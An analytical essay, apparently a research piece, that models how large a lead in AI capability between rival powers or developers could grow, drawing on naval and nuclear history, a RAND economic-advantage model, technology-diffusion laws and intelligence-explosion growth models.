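Suppose that both sides take equally long to turn a design into weapons in service. The gap between their newest weapons is then the gap that existed between their laboratories when the designs were fixed. If progress has been exponential at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the same in the field as in the laboratory. If progress has accelerated, the ratio is smaller in the field. For example, suppose the lead is six months and weapons take two years to build. If capability doubles every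 month now but doubled every eight months when the designs were fixed, the leader's laboratories are 64 times as capable as the follower's, but its newest weapons are only 1.7 times as capable.

Building weapons in quantity also takes time. If both sides build at the same rate, the leader's margin in new weapons is that rate multiplied by its lead. Germany's programme from 1908 was four ships a year. At that rate, a four-month lead gives a margin of little more than one ship.

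Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up production too, with robot factories that build more robot factories and economic growth in the tens of percent a year. But even at 30% a year, an economy takes about two years and eight months to double, which is much longer than a lead of months.

His case for a lead of months therefore relies on weapons that need little building, such as hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and engineered pathogens. D could be close to zero for a computer attack, because the attacker can copy a program at once. The three historical cases don't test such weapons, but they make a quick victory through better ships, aircraft or missiles look unlikely unless factories speed up about as much as research.

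Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of a couple of years would let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. But nobody has tried such an attack before, and a few surviving warheads could still destroy cities. If the follower had 25 warheads, as the Soviet Union did in 1951, and the chance of destroying each were independent of the rest, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance against each one to have a 95% chance of destroying them all.

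### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

A lead might also decide a contest slowly, through economic growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing blocs whose AI can do any work a human can. Sytsma calls an economic advantage decisive when economic feedback makes an initial lead in capability or deployment reinforce itself, widening the gaps in productivity and income until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. He calls a temporary lead a first-mover advantage. The two differ in whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so a small lead can be decisive in his sense while a large one is not.

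The model follows the gaps between the blocs in technology (Δx), in the deployment of AI across the economy (Δz), in hardware (Δh) and in income per head (Δy). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 1 means that the leader has 2.7 times as much as the follower. Once the head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

rate of change of Δx = λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

rate of change of Δz = λz·Δz + ρ·Δx − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

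rate of change of Δh = λh·Δh + μ·Δy

Negative λ terms represent imitation and other forces that close gaps. Three other terms represent the feedback that opens them. Wider deployment yields experience that improves the technology (β), better technology leads to wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term holds deployment back when there isn't enough hardware. If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware is the limit. If investment adjusts slowly, the gap takes longer to open.

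When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades if

λx + λz < 0 and βρ < λx·λz.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else acted on it. The product of λx and λz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though AI is not improving itself. Once the growth rate settles, the logarithmic gap doubles about every seven years. A technology ratio of 1.65 then becomes 2.7 after seven years and 7.4 after fourteen.

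When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by reinvesting its income. If λx is negative, a sufficient condition is

βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the lead grows once β exceeds 0.2. With μ at 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8 for the lead to grow, but the highest value Sytsma considered was 1. His range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to what the world now spends on cloud computing, and the high end would be a wartime effort.

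Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx. In his model, any lead in technology then adds to itself faster than diffusion can close it, whatever the other values are.

He ran the model 4,000 times with random values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The table shows how often the lead faded and how often it grew into a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but the income gap had not reached a hundredfold.

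| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A head start eight times as long makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades. This is because doubling all the gaps in the model's equations doubles their rates of change, so the size of a lead affects how soon it becomes large but not whether it grows. The model therefore has no minimum gap that decides a contest. A lead may also grow very slowly. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years.

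Recursive self-improvement accounts for most of the extreme results. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Of the rest, 80 reached that gap through reinvestment in hardware and two through only the loop between deployment and technology. Sytsma's companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

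Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of his draws were positive and bound to diverge. About four-fifths of all runs diverged, but that share partly reflects the range he chose, so it doesn't estimate how likely divergence is.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself doubtful. He derived it by assuming that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after diffusion. On these assumptions, the logarithmic gap widens by about 0.5 a year. In the equation, however, λx makes the gap widen in proportion to its current size, so the equation matches his estimate only when the gap is 1. At a gap of 2, where the leader's technology is 7.4 times as good, the gap widens twice as fast in the model as in his estimate.

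Sytsma also simulated a strong policy of denial, in which the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware once the leader was five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the policy prevented it in 93% of those without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with one. When the follower acted earlier, the policy succeeded in about a quarter of the runs with an explosion.

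Sytsma presents the results as a guide to the direction of competitive pressure and warns against reading them as forecasts. The model has a single good and fixed coefficients, and leaves out trade in goods, third countries and alliances. It also assumes that operators keep control of their AI. Relaxing the assumption that AI can replace all human labour, as an appendix does, changes how quickly deployment raises income but does not rule out a decisive advantage. Sytsma adds that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in the model could settle at a very large but finite size. He leaves open whether a much richer bloc could turn its income into military or political control.

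### Where the threshold lies

How large a gap must be to decide a contest depends on what the leader wants to do. Britain kept command of the sea with an advantage of 1.6 or 1.7 to one in ships of similar quality. The coalition needed a lead of decades in technology already in service to destroy Iraq's army with so few losses of its own. Disarming a nuclear state requires near-certain success against every warhead, which no ratio of forces guarantees. An economic contest may need a far larger gap. With Sytsma's hundredfold gap, a leader that spends 10% of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire output each year.

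These gaps are in what each side has deployed, and they can persist after a follower has caught up in the laboratory. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match the American frontier in January 2025. Efficient models do not by themselves close a gap in deployment or infrastructure.

A lead also has to last long enough for its holder to build enough of the new technology to win, and then to use it. The United States would have had enough atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union only in 1948, with about a year of its monopoly left, if it had needed 50, and only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, if it had needed 170.

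A country needs a larger lead to defeat a coalition than to defeat a single rival. Until 1909, the British Admiralty's standard was a navy as strong as the next two combined. It then adopted a 60% margin over Germany alone, which would have given Britain only 80% of the combined strength of two rivals of Germany's size. A 60% margin over both together would have required a fleet 3.2 times the size of each rival's. Britain could accept the lower standard because it had come to terms with France and Russia, and because Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet. The Gulf War is a poor guide to the lead needed against a coalition, since the coalition in that war had the better technology.

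A lead of a few months is least likely to decide a contest when the leader has to build factories, ships or missiles before it can use its advantage. The lead could matter more in an attack carried out entirely by software. Nobody knows how large a gap such an attack would require, because nobody has yet disabled a major power's armed forces this way.

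## Economists' models of a follower that learns from the leader

In Sytsma's model, imitation closes a fixed share of the logarithmic gap each year, but economists have also used other rules for how a follower learns from a leader. The choice of rule matters little when the leader advances slowly and a great deal when it advances fast.

A is again the leader's capability, B is the follower's, and g is the leader's growth rate, so A grows as e^(gt). At g = 0.1 a month, the leader's capability doubles about every seven months. The speed of diffusion, φ or δ, is also a rate per month, and its exact meaning depends on the rule. To isolate the effect of diffusion, we assume for now that the follower does no research of its own.

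### Why a fixed lag seemed unreasonable

The first of these rules came from research on education. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that education matters most when technology is changing, because educated people are quicker to judge and adopt new methods. Other economists at the time usually treated education as making workers more productive at a given job. Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American farms, where better-educated farmers took up profitable innovations earlier. It made sense for farmers who understood less of the technical journals to wait and see whether their neighbours succeeded.

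Nelson and Phelps compared the technology in use with the technology that would be in use if every new method spread instantly. The leader in their models is the stock of known techniques, rather than a rival country or firm. In their first model, practice trails knowledge by a fixed time, which education shortens. This is the formula A(t − L) again. They thought it unreasonable that the lag did not depend on how profitable the unused techniques were, since someone with more untried improvements to choose from has more to gain by adopting one.

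In their second model, the follower's progress is proportional to the gap:

dB/dt = φ(A − B).

Dividing by B shows that the follower's growth rate is φ(A/B − 1), which is small when the follower is close and large when it is far behind. The ratio therefore settles at the level where the follower also grows at rate g:

A/B = 1 + g/φ.

The calendar lag, or the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, is ln(1 + g/φ)/g months. Nelson and Phelps let φ rise with education and concluded that the return to education is higher when technology improves faster. They called their models "only partial" and "excessively simple".

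If φ is 0.1 a month, a tenth of the gap closes each month. This value is illustrative, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar rate of 10.6% for two rival AI powers, fitted to a scenario rather than measured. With φ fixed, faster progress by the leader widens the capability gap but shortens the calendar lag. If the leader grows at 0.1 a month, it ends up twice as capable as the follower, with a lag of 6.9 months. At 0.2 a month, the ratio is 3 and the lag is 5.5 months. At 1 a month, the ratio is 11 and the lag is 2.4 months.

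The lag shrinks even though diffusion is no faster. Under this rule an advance takes ten months on average to reach the follower, but about a tenth of each month's advances arrive within a month. When the leader is growing very fast, the few recent advances that have reached the follower outweigh all earlier ones. They keep the follower only a short time behind the leader, though with a small fraction of its capability.

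### The log-gap law and the logistic law

Sytsma's imitation term is an example of what can be called the log-gap law, in which the follower closes a fixed share δ of the gap between the logarithms:

d(ln B)/dt = δ(ln A − ln B).

Once the follower grows as fast as the leader, the logarithmic gap between them is ln(A/B) = g/δ, which is proportional to the growth rate g. Dividing the gap by g gives a calendar lag of 1/δ, which does not depend on the pace of progress. At δ = 0.1 per month, the lag is ten months.

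In the logistic law, the follower's growth rate is

d(ln B)/dt = φ(1 − B/A).

This too rises as the follower falls further behind, but it can never exceed φ. If g is below φ, the ratio settles at

A/B = 1/(1 − g/φ).

If g reaches φ, there is no level at which the follower keeps pace, and it falls behind without limit.

The three laws give almost the same growth rate for the follower when the gap is small. If the leader is at 100, the follower is at 90 and the diffusion rate is 0.1 a month, the follower grows at about 1% a month under all three. If the follower is at 1 instead, it grows at 990% a month under Nelson and Phelps's law, 46% under the log-gap law and just under 10% under the logistic law. The table shows the long-run ratio A/B under each law, with the calendar lag in months in brackets.

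| Leader's growth rate a month | Leader's doubling time | Nelson and Phelps | Log-gap law | Logistic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 months | 1.5 (8.1) | 1.6 (10) | 2 (13.9) |
| 0.09 | 7.7 months | 1.9 (7.1) | 2.5 (10) | 10 (25.6) |
| 0.1 | 6.9 months | 2 (6.9) | 2.7 (10) | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.5 months | 3 (5.5) | 7.4 (10) | no limit |
| 1 | 3 weeks | 11 (2.4) | 22,000 (10) | no limit |

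Under the logistic law, a modest acceleration can change the outcome completely. Raising g from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the ratio from 2 to 10. At exactly 0.1, the ratio rises by 0.1 every month for as long as the process lasts, and at 0.2 it eventually doubles every seven months.

These are long-run figures, and a burst of fast progress may end before the ratio reaches them. Suppose the log-gap law holds and the leader's growth rate jumps from 0.1 to 1 a month for half a year. The ratio then rises from 2.7 to about 160, far below the long-run figure of 22,000. Under Nelson and Phelps's law, the ratio adjusts much faster and reaches almost 11 in the same six months.

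Which law applies depends partly on the scale used to measure capability, because the log-gap law is Nelson and Phelps's law applied to logarithms. Ho and colleagues found that each additional point on their capability index multiplies the length of task an AI system can complete by the same factor. A follower that closes a tenth of the gap on that index each month therefore follows the log-gap law in task length. A follower that closes a tenth of the gap in task length each month follows Nelson and Phelps's law, and will stay much closer to the leader if progress is fast.

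### A leader whose growth rate keeps rising

So far g has been constant, or has jumped once. Now let g itself grow at a steady rate α, so that the leader's doubling time keeps shrinking. Write x for the logarithmic gap, ln(A/B). Under the log-gap law,

dx/dt = g − δx,

and x tends to g/(α + δ). Since g keeps rising, the gap grows without bound. The calendar lag, however, tends to a constant, ln(1 + α/δ)/α.

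With α and δ both at 0.1 a month, the leader's growth rate g doubles about every seven months and the lag settles at 6.9 months. When g is 0.2 a month, the leader is 2.7 times as capable as the follower. Seven months later, g is 0.4 and the ratio is 7.4. After another seven months, g is 0.8 and the ratio is 55. The lag is still 6.9 months, so someone tracking only the lag would miss the widening gap in capability.

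The other two laws don't keep the gap bounded either. Under Nelson and Phelps's law, the ratio rises far more slowly, roughly in proportion to g, while the lag shrinks towards zero. Under the logistic law, the follower can no longer keep up once g exceeds φ.

The gap stays bounded while progress accelerates only if diffusion speeds up too. If δ rises in proportion to g, so that δ = g/K for some constant K, the logarithmic gap tends to K, and the calendar lag shrinks in proportion to the leader's doubling time. Under Nelson and Phelps's law, diffusion must also speed up in proportion to g, while under the logistic law φ must stay above g by at least a fixed percentage.

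Faster diffusion helps the follower, but may not be enough if progress accelerates more. Suppose that g and δ both start at 0.1 a month, and that progress becomes ten times as fast while diffusion becomes only five times as fast. Under the log-gap law, the long-run ratio rises from 2.7 to 7.4, and it would keep growing if progress kept accelerating more than diffusion. With the same rates under the logistic law, the follower would keep falling further behind.

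The gap can stay bounded even if diffusion responds late. A follower that uses its own AI to copy the leader would probably copy at a speed set by AI some months old. If δ is proportional to the value g had five months earlier, and α is 0.1 a month, the logarithmic gap settles at 1.65 times K. With K = 1, the delay raises the ratio from 2.7 to 5.2. This case is more hopeful for the follower than the one Kokotajlo described to Davidson, in which the follower's AI is too weak to copy effectively and proportionality fails.

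Some of the leader's progress may also reach the follower immediately, as Kokotajlo's wind does. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000), a study of manufacturing productivity in rich countries, uses a version of the log-gap law that allows for this. If a share β of the leader's growth reaches the follower at once and the rest diffuses at rate δ, the long-run logarithmic gap is (1 − β)g/δ. Sharing half of all progress immediately therefore halves both the gap and the lag. But the gap still grows in proportion to g, unless the leader keeps a smaller share to itself as progress speeds up.

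### Whether being far behind helps

The three laws make different assumptions about a follower that is far behind the leader. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that backward countries could grow quickly by adopting what others had already invented. This advantage is strongest in Nelson and Phelps's law, where the follower's growth rate rises without limit as the gap widens.

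A later model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin gives one reason for such behaviour. In it, a follower pays to copy each new product, and copying costs less the further behind the follower is. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) showed in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* that if this cost falls towards zero for a follower far enough behind, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. If the cost instead falls towards some minimum above zero, the model produces the logistic law, and a follower that can't afford to copy quickly enough falls further and further behind. The laws therefore differ largely in whether copying ever becomes nearly free.

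Economists have several reasons to doubt that a follower can easily use what the leader has learned. Technology often suits the conditions in which its inventors work, such as plentiful machinery and skilled staff. Basu and Weil (1996) showed in *Appropriate Technology and Growth* that improvements then spread slowly even when knowledge flows freely and adoption costs nothing, although countries with identical policies still converge in the end. Copying also takes skill. When Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine during the Second World War, American engineers needed ten months to redraw them for their own use. Griffith and colleagues cite this case to explain why a country's own research helps it absorb research done elsewhere, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

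The logistic law also comes from the study of epidemics. If people adopt a technology after meeting someone who already uses it, adoption is slow when there are few users, fastest when half the population has adopted it, and slow again when few people are left to adopt it. *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence* (2026) applies this idea to Central and Eastern European countries catching up with a moving frontier.

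The log-gap law has less theory behind it. Its appeal is mostly practical, because economists usually work with growth rates and logarithms, and they can estimate it with standard methods.

### Benhabib and Spiegel's 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel wanted to know whether poor countries are bound to end up growing as fast as the leader, or whether some could fall behind for good. They wrote a single equation that includes all three laws:

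d(ln B)/dt = (φ/s)(1 − (B/A)^s).

Setting s to −1 gives Nelson and Phelps's law, setting it to 1 gives the logistic law, and letting it approach 0 gives the log-gap law. They added a term for each country's own innovation and let both innovation and φ rise with the schooling of its adults. They then estimated s from the growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, with the United States as the leader. The work was later published as a chapter in the *Handbook of Economic Growth* (2005).

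Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates of s lie between 0.8 and 3.2, depending on how they measured schooling and which other country characteristics they included. They read this as support for the logistic law. The evidence against Nelson and Phelps's law is fairly strong, since every estimate is more than two standard errors above −1. But none is two standard errors above 0, so the data don't clearly distinguish the logistic law from the log-gap law. This is unfortunate because the logistic law, unlike the log-gap law, allows a follower to fall behind without limit.

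In the preferred version of the model, a country could grow faster than the United States only if its adults over 25 averaged at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Other versions put the threshold between 1.3 and 2.75 years. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 did grow more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

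This result is less striking than it looks. Benhabib and Spiegel fitted the threshold to the same 35 years of growth, and they don't present the comparison as a formal test. They contrast the 22 out of 27 with the whole sample, where they say 49 of 84 countries grew faster than the United States, but their own list of growth rates shows only 32 that did. By that list, 29 of the 56 countries above the threshold also fell behind, so low schooling raised the chance of falling behind but was far from the only cause.

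The threshold also rises when the leader speeds up. By 1995 Americans had more schooling, which in the model makes the United States innovate faster, and the minimum for other countries had risen to 1.95 years. Schooling in most countries had increased by much more than the minimum had. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it, with productivity between 12% and 15% of the American level.

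### From countries to AI developers

The evidence about countries comes from much slower growth. American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in Benhabib and Spiegel's data. The four-month doubling in the length of task that AI systems can complete is a growth rate more than a hundred times as high, though the two quantities measure different things. Faster growth need not leave the follower further behind, because the long-run ratio between follower and leader depends only on the leader's growth rate, g, relative to the speed of diffusion. But for that ratio to be the same, AI advances would have to spread more than a hundred times as fast as productivity does between countries.

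The countries in the data were also never very far apart compared with the gaps in the table above. In 1960 Tanzania, the least productive country, was behind the United States by a factor of about 11. No economist has observed whether a follower behind by a factor of a thousand still closes a fixed share of the logarithmic gap, and the laws' predictions differ most for such followers.

Rival AI developers are more like the industries Griffith and colleagues studied than like Mali and the United States, because the followers have expert staff and do research themselves. Their study covered 13 manufacturing industries in 12 rich countries between 1970 and 1992. Average productivity in manufacturing as a whole rose from 68% of the leading country's level in 1971 to 81% in 1990, and countries that spent more on research caught up faster. This suggests a high φ between well-funded laboratories,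 although the leaders here, too, advanced by only a few percent a year.

The historical evidence is less clear on whether diffusion speeds up with progress. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, traced 25 major technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. A technology took 42 years on average to arrive in a country, but the delay has shortened over time, most of all in the countries that used to be slowest.

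Even so, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the later divergence to how intensively countries used each technology after it arrived, a difference that has widened for more recent inventions. Sytsma makes the equivalent point about AI in discussing DeepSeek-R1 and the gap in deployment.

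AI may change φ. In the country models, φ depends mainly on schooling, which takes decades to change. An AI system that can read a rival's papers and rewrite its software might do in days the kind of work that took American engineers ten months. Diffusion would then speed up for the same reason as research. However, in Nelson and Phelps's model, the leader is a body of knowledge open to anyone able to understand it, whereas an AI company can stop publishing or keep its best model for itself. That would lower φ just as g was rising.

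The laws also assume that g stays the same when φ changes. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why anyone would pay for research if everyone soon got the results for free, and conclude that either imitation must be costly or innovation must bring some advantage. If every advance leaked within days, an AI company would find it harder to raise money for the next one. Fast diffusion could then limit the gap both by bringing the follower closer and by slowing the leader.

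## When AI does the research

The economists' models take the leader's growth rate as given. With recursive self-improvement, that rate would depend on how capable the leader's AI already is. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better one, which could then do the same. In practice, AI might find cheaper ways to train a model, design faster chips, or write better software around an existing model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts all of these as recursive self-improvement, even when people still do almost all the work.

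### A curve that turns vertical

The usual model of this feedback is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability, k sets the overall pace, and r says how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and capability would become infinite at some finite date t*. The solution in that case is

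A(t) = [(r − 1) · k · (t* − t)]^(−1/(r − 1)).

Write τ for the time the leader has left before t*. A follower on the same path, L months behind, has τ + L left. Dividing one capability by the other cancels k and leaves

leader's capability / follower's capability = (1 + L/τ)^(1/(r − 1)).

The table gives this ratio for a six-month lead.

| Time left before the curve turns vertical | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
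|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 49 | 7 | 2.6 |

The lead stays at six months throughout, as it does for any two parties on a shared path. Stronger feedback makes the ratio smaller at each of these dates, because a higher r concentrates more of the growth in the last moments, so less of it has happened with a month to go.

Nobody knows t* in advance, but the formula can be rewritten in terms of the leader's present growth rate g, which is measurable. Since g = 1/((r − 1)τ), the ratio is (1 + (r − 1)gL)^(1/(r − 1)). With r = 2, a six-month lead and a present growth rate of one third per month, the ratio is 3. If the leader had grown at that rate throughout the six months, the ratio would be 7.4.

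Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off, and the same could be true of this steeper curve. Progress might reach the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, of available training data, or of the particular AI that began the process. The curve could still fit well over a wide range of capability before that happens.

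A ceiling on capability also limits how long a large gap can last. Suppose r is 2, the lead is six months, and growth stops one month before t*. The leader is then seven times as capable as the follower, but the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later. The leader has only those six months to use its advantage, unless the follower's AI stalls at a lower level, a possibility Ord raises but doesn't settle.

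Some measures of capability could become infinite, and then an infinite ratio between the leader and a follower may mean very little. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between failures. If the leader's system stops failing, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. A follower whose system succeeds 99.9% of the time would be infinitely far behind in time between failures but almost level in success rate. Ord considers the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, a somewhat similar measure.

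### Software progress on fixed hardware

New chips take years to design and manufacture, so a very fast explosion would have to come mainly from software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, asks whether software could sustain one on its own. They assume that AI can do all AI research and that computing power then stays fixed.

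One toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, then four researchers need four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, progress would then become infinite after eight months.

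The outcome depends on how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Eth and Davidson call this number r, but it isn't the exponent in the growth law, so it is R here. Progress accelerates if R is above 1. If A grows as the R-th power of cumulative research, and the research done each month is proportional to A, the exponent in the growth law is

r = 2 − 1/R.

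An R of 1 therefore gives exponential growth, and an R of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5. The exponent approaches 2 only as R goes to infinity, so the r = 2 column in the table is an extreme case.

Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates of R from Epoch AI, which had compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A rougher calculation for algorithms in general gave about 4. These figures leave out some gains, such as new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4.

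They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the period studied, and much of the researchers' success may have come from larger experiments or from easy discoveries that became available at each new scale. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson thought an explosion "at least decently likely". Their final range includes values below and above 1, so it doesn't show whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

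For a lead of a few months, whether progress fizzles may matter less than it seems, because even a fizzle can open a large, though temporary, gap. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month, as in one of their examples. If R is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. When a follower six months behind automated its own research, the leader would be about 14 times as capable. That ratio would fall to 3.3 a year after the leader's automation and 1.8 after two years. If R is 2, the leader's capability curve becomes vertical after 3.4 months, before the follower has automated anything.

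Davidson and colleagues later split R into two effects, in a model from 2026 that Ord discusses. Their growth law is

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β),

where C is computing power and δ is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output if they duplicate one another's work, and λ measures how much of the extra effort counts. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that A here is the efficiency of AI and not its intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors cleverer.

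### Ord and generation time

Ord mainly objects that these growth laws treat improvement as continuous. An AI system has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can begin work on the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time. In the growth laws it is effectively zero, so capability compounds infinitely often in any period, however short.

He replaces the growth law with a list of generations. The n-th generation takes a time T_n and adds an amount ΔA_n to capability. His theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if,

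- the sum of all the generation times T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the gains ΔA_n is infinite.

Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite in finitely many rounds. The curve can turn vertical only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, which requires generation time to fall towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, and the curve never turns vertical, however large the gains. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the total is two years, and the curve turns vertical even if each round adds only one point.

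The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this second kind in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement may already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But that software contributes only a small part of the system's research ability, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better methods for a model's main training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

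Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If software became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Repeating this could make the runs shorter and shorter. Ord accepts the mechanism but expects training runs to reach some minimum length.

He therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over and shortens each generation. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability levels off.

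Accelerating growth can widen a lead enormously even if capability remains finite at every date. Ord gives the example of capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, capability grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A leader six months ahead would then be 6 times as capable as its follower after six months, and about 220 times as capable after twelve.

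This supports Ord's remark about the winner taking all, but he makes it only in passing, and his model doesn't include a rival. We have to add one to see how far generation time limits a lead.

### How many generations fit into a lead

If two developers follow the same path and one leads by L months, the ratio of their capabilities is the combined gain of all the generations the leader completed in the last L months. A six-month lead can contain one six-month generation or six one-month generations. The table shows how far ahead the leader is if every generation brings the same percentage gain.

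| Generation time | Generations in six months | 10% gain each | 50% gain each | 100% gain each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 months | 3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 6 | 1.8 | 11 | 64 |
| 1 week | 26 | 12 | 38,000 | 67 million |

A minimum generation time limits the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, provided that the gain per generation also stops growing. If each generation doubles capability and takes at least a month, a six-month lead produces at most a 64-fold gap. If the minimum is a week, the limit rises to about 67 million. Whether the minimum is months or weeks therefore matters more to the follower than whether generation time could ever reach zero.

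If each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last, a minimum generation time doesn't limit the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A leader one generation ahead is first twice as capable as the follower, then 3 times, 7 times and 43 times.

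A lead can also be shorter than a generation, in which case the gap depends on when the two are compared. If a generation takes six months and the lead is three, the leader is one generation ahead for three months, and then both have the same generation for the next three. A follower that copies each new model as it appears could also keep the gap to about one generation, however many the leader completes.

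Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and for the later stage in which it practises on tasks with checkable answers. He shows that nobody can tell from a limited run of data whether growth will turn vertical, because that depends on the whole future curve. Estimating the value of a lead is easier, because it requires only the number of generations the leader has completed since it was where the follower is now, and the gain from each.

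### A follower at half the pace

A follower with fewer chips than the leader usually takes longer to get through each stage of development. In the growth law from Davidson and colleagues, a developer with half as much computing power progresses at half the pace at every level of capability if λ is 1, and at 71% of the pace if λ is 0.5.

Suppose the leader is six months from some milestone, such as AI that can do all of its research. The follower is three months behind and moves at half the leader's pace. The follower's remaining work would take the leader nine months, so it takes the follower 18. The follower therefore reaches the milestone 12 months after the leader.

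In general, if the leader is D months from the milestone and the follower is L months behind at a fraction p of its pace, the follower arrives

(D + L)/p − D

months after the leader. At equal pace this is simply L. At half the pace it is D + 2L, so the delay depends on how far away the milestone is as well as on today's lead. With a milestone two years away, the same follower would arrive 30 months late.

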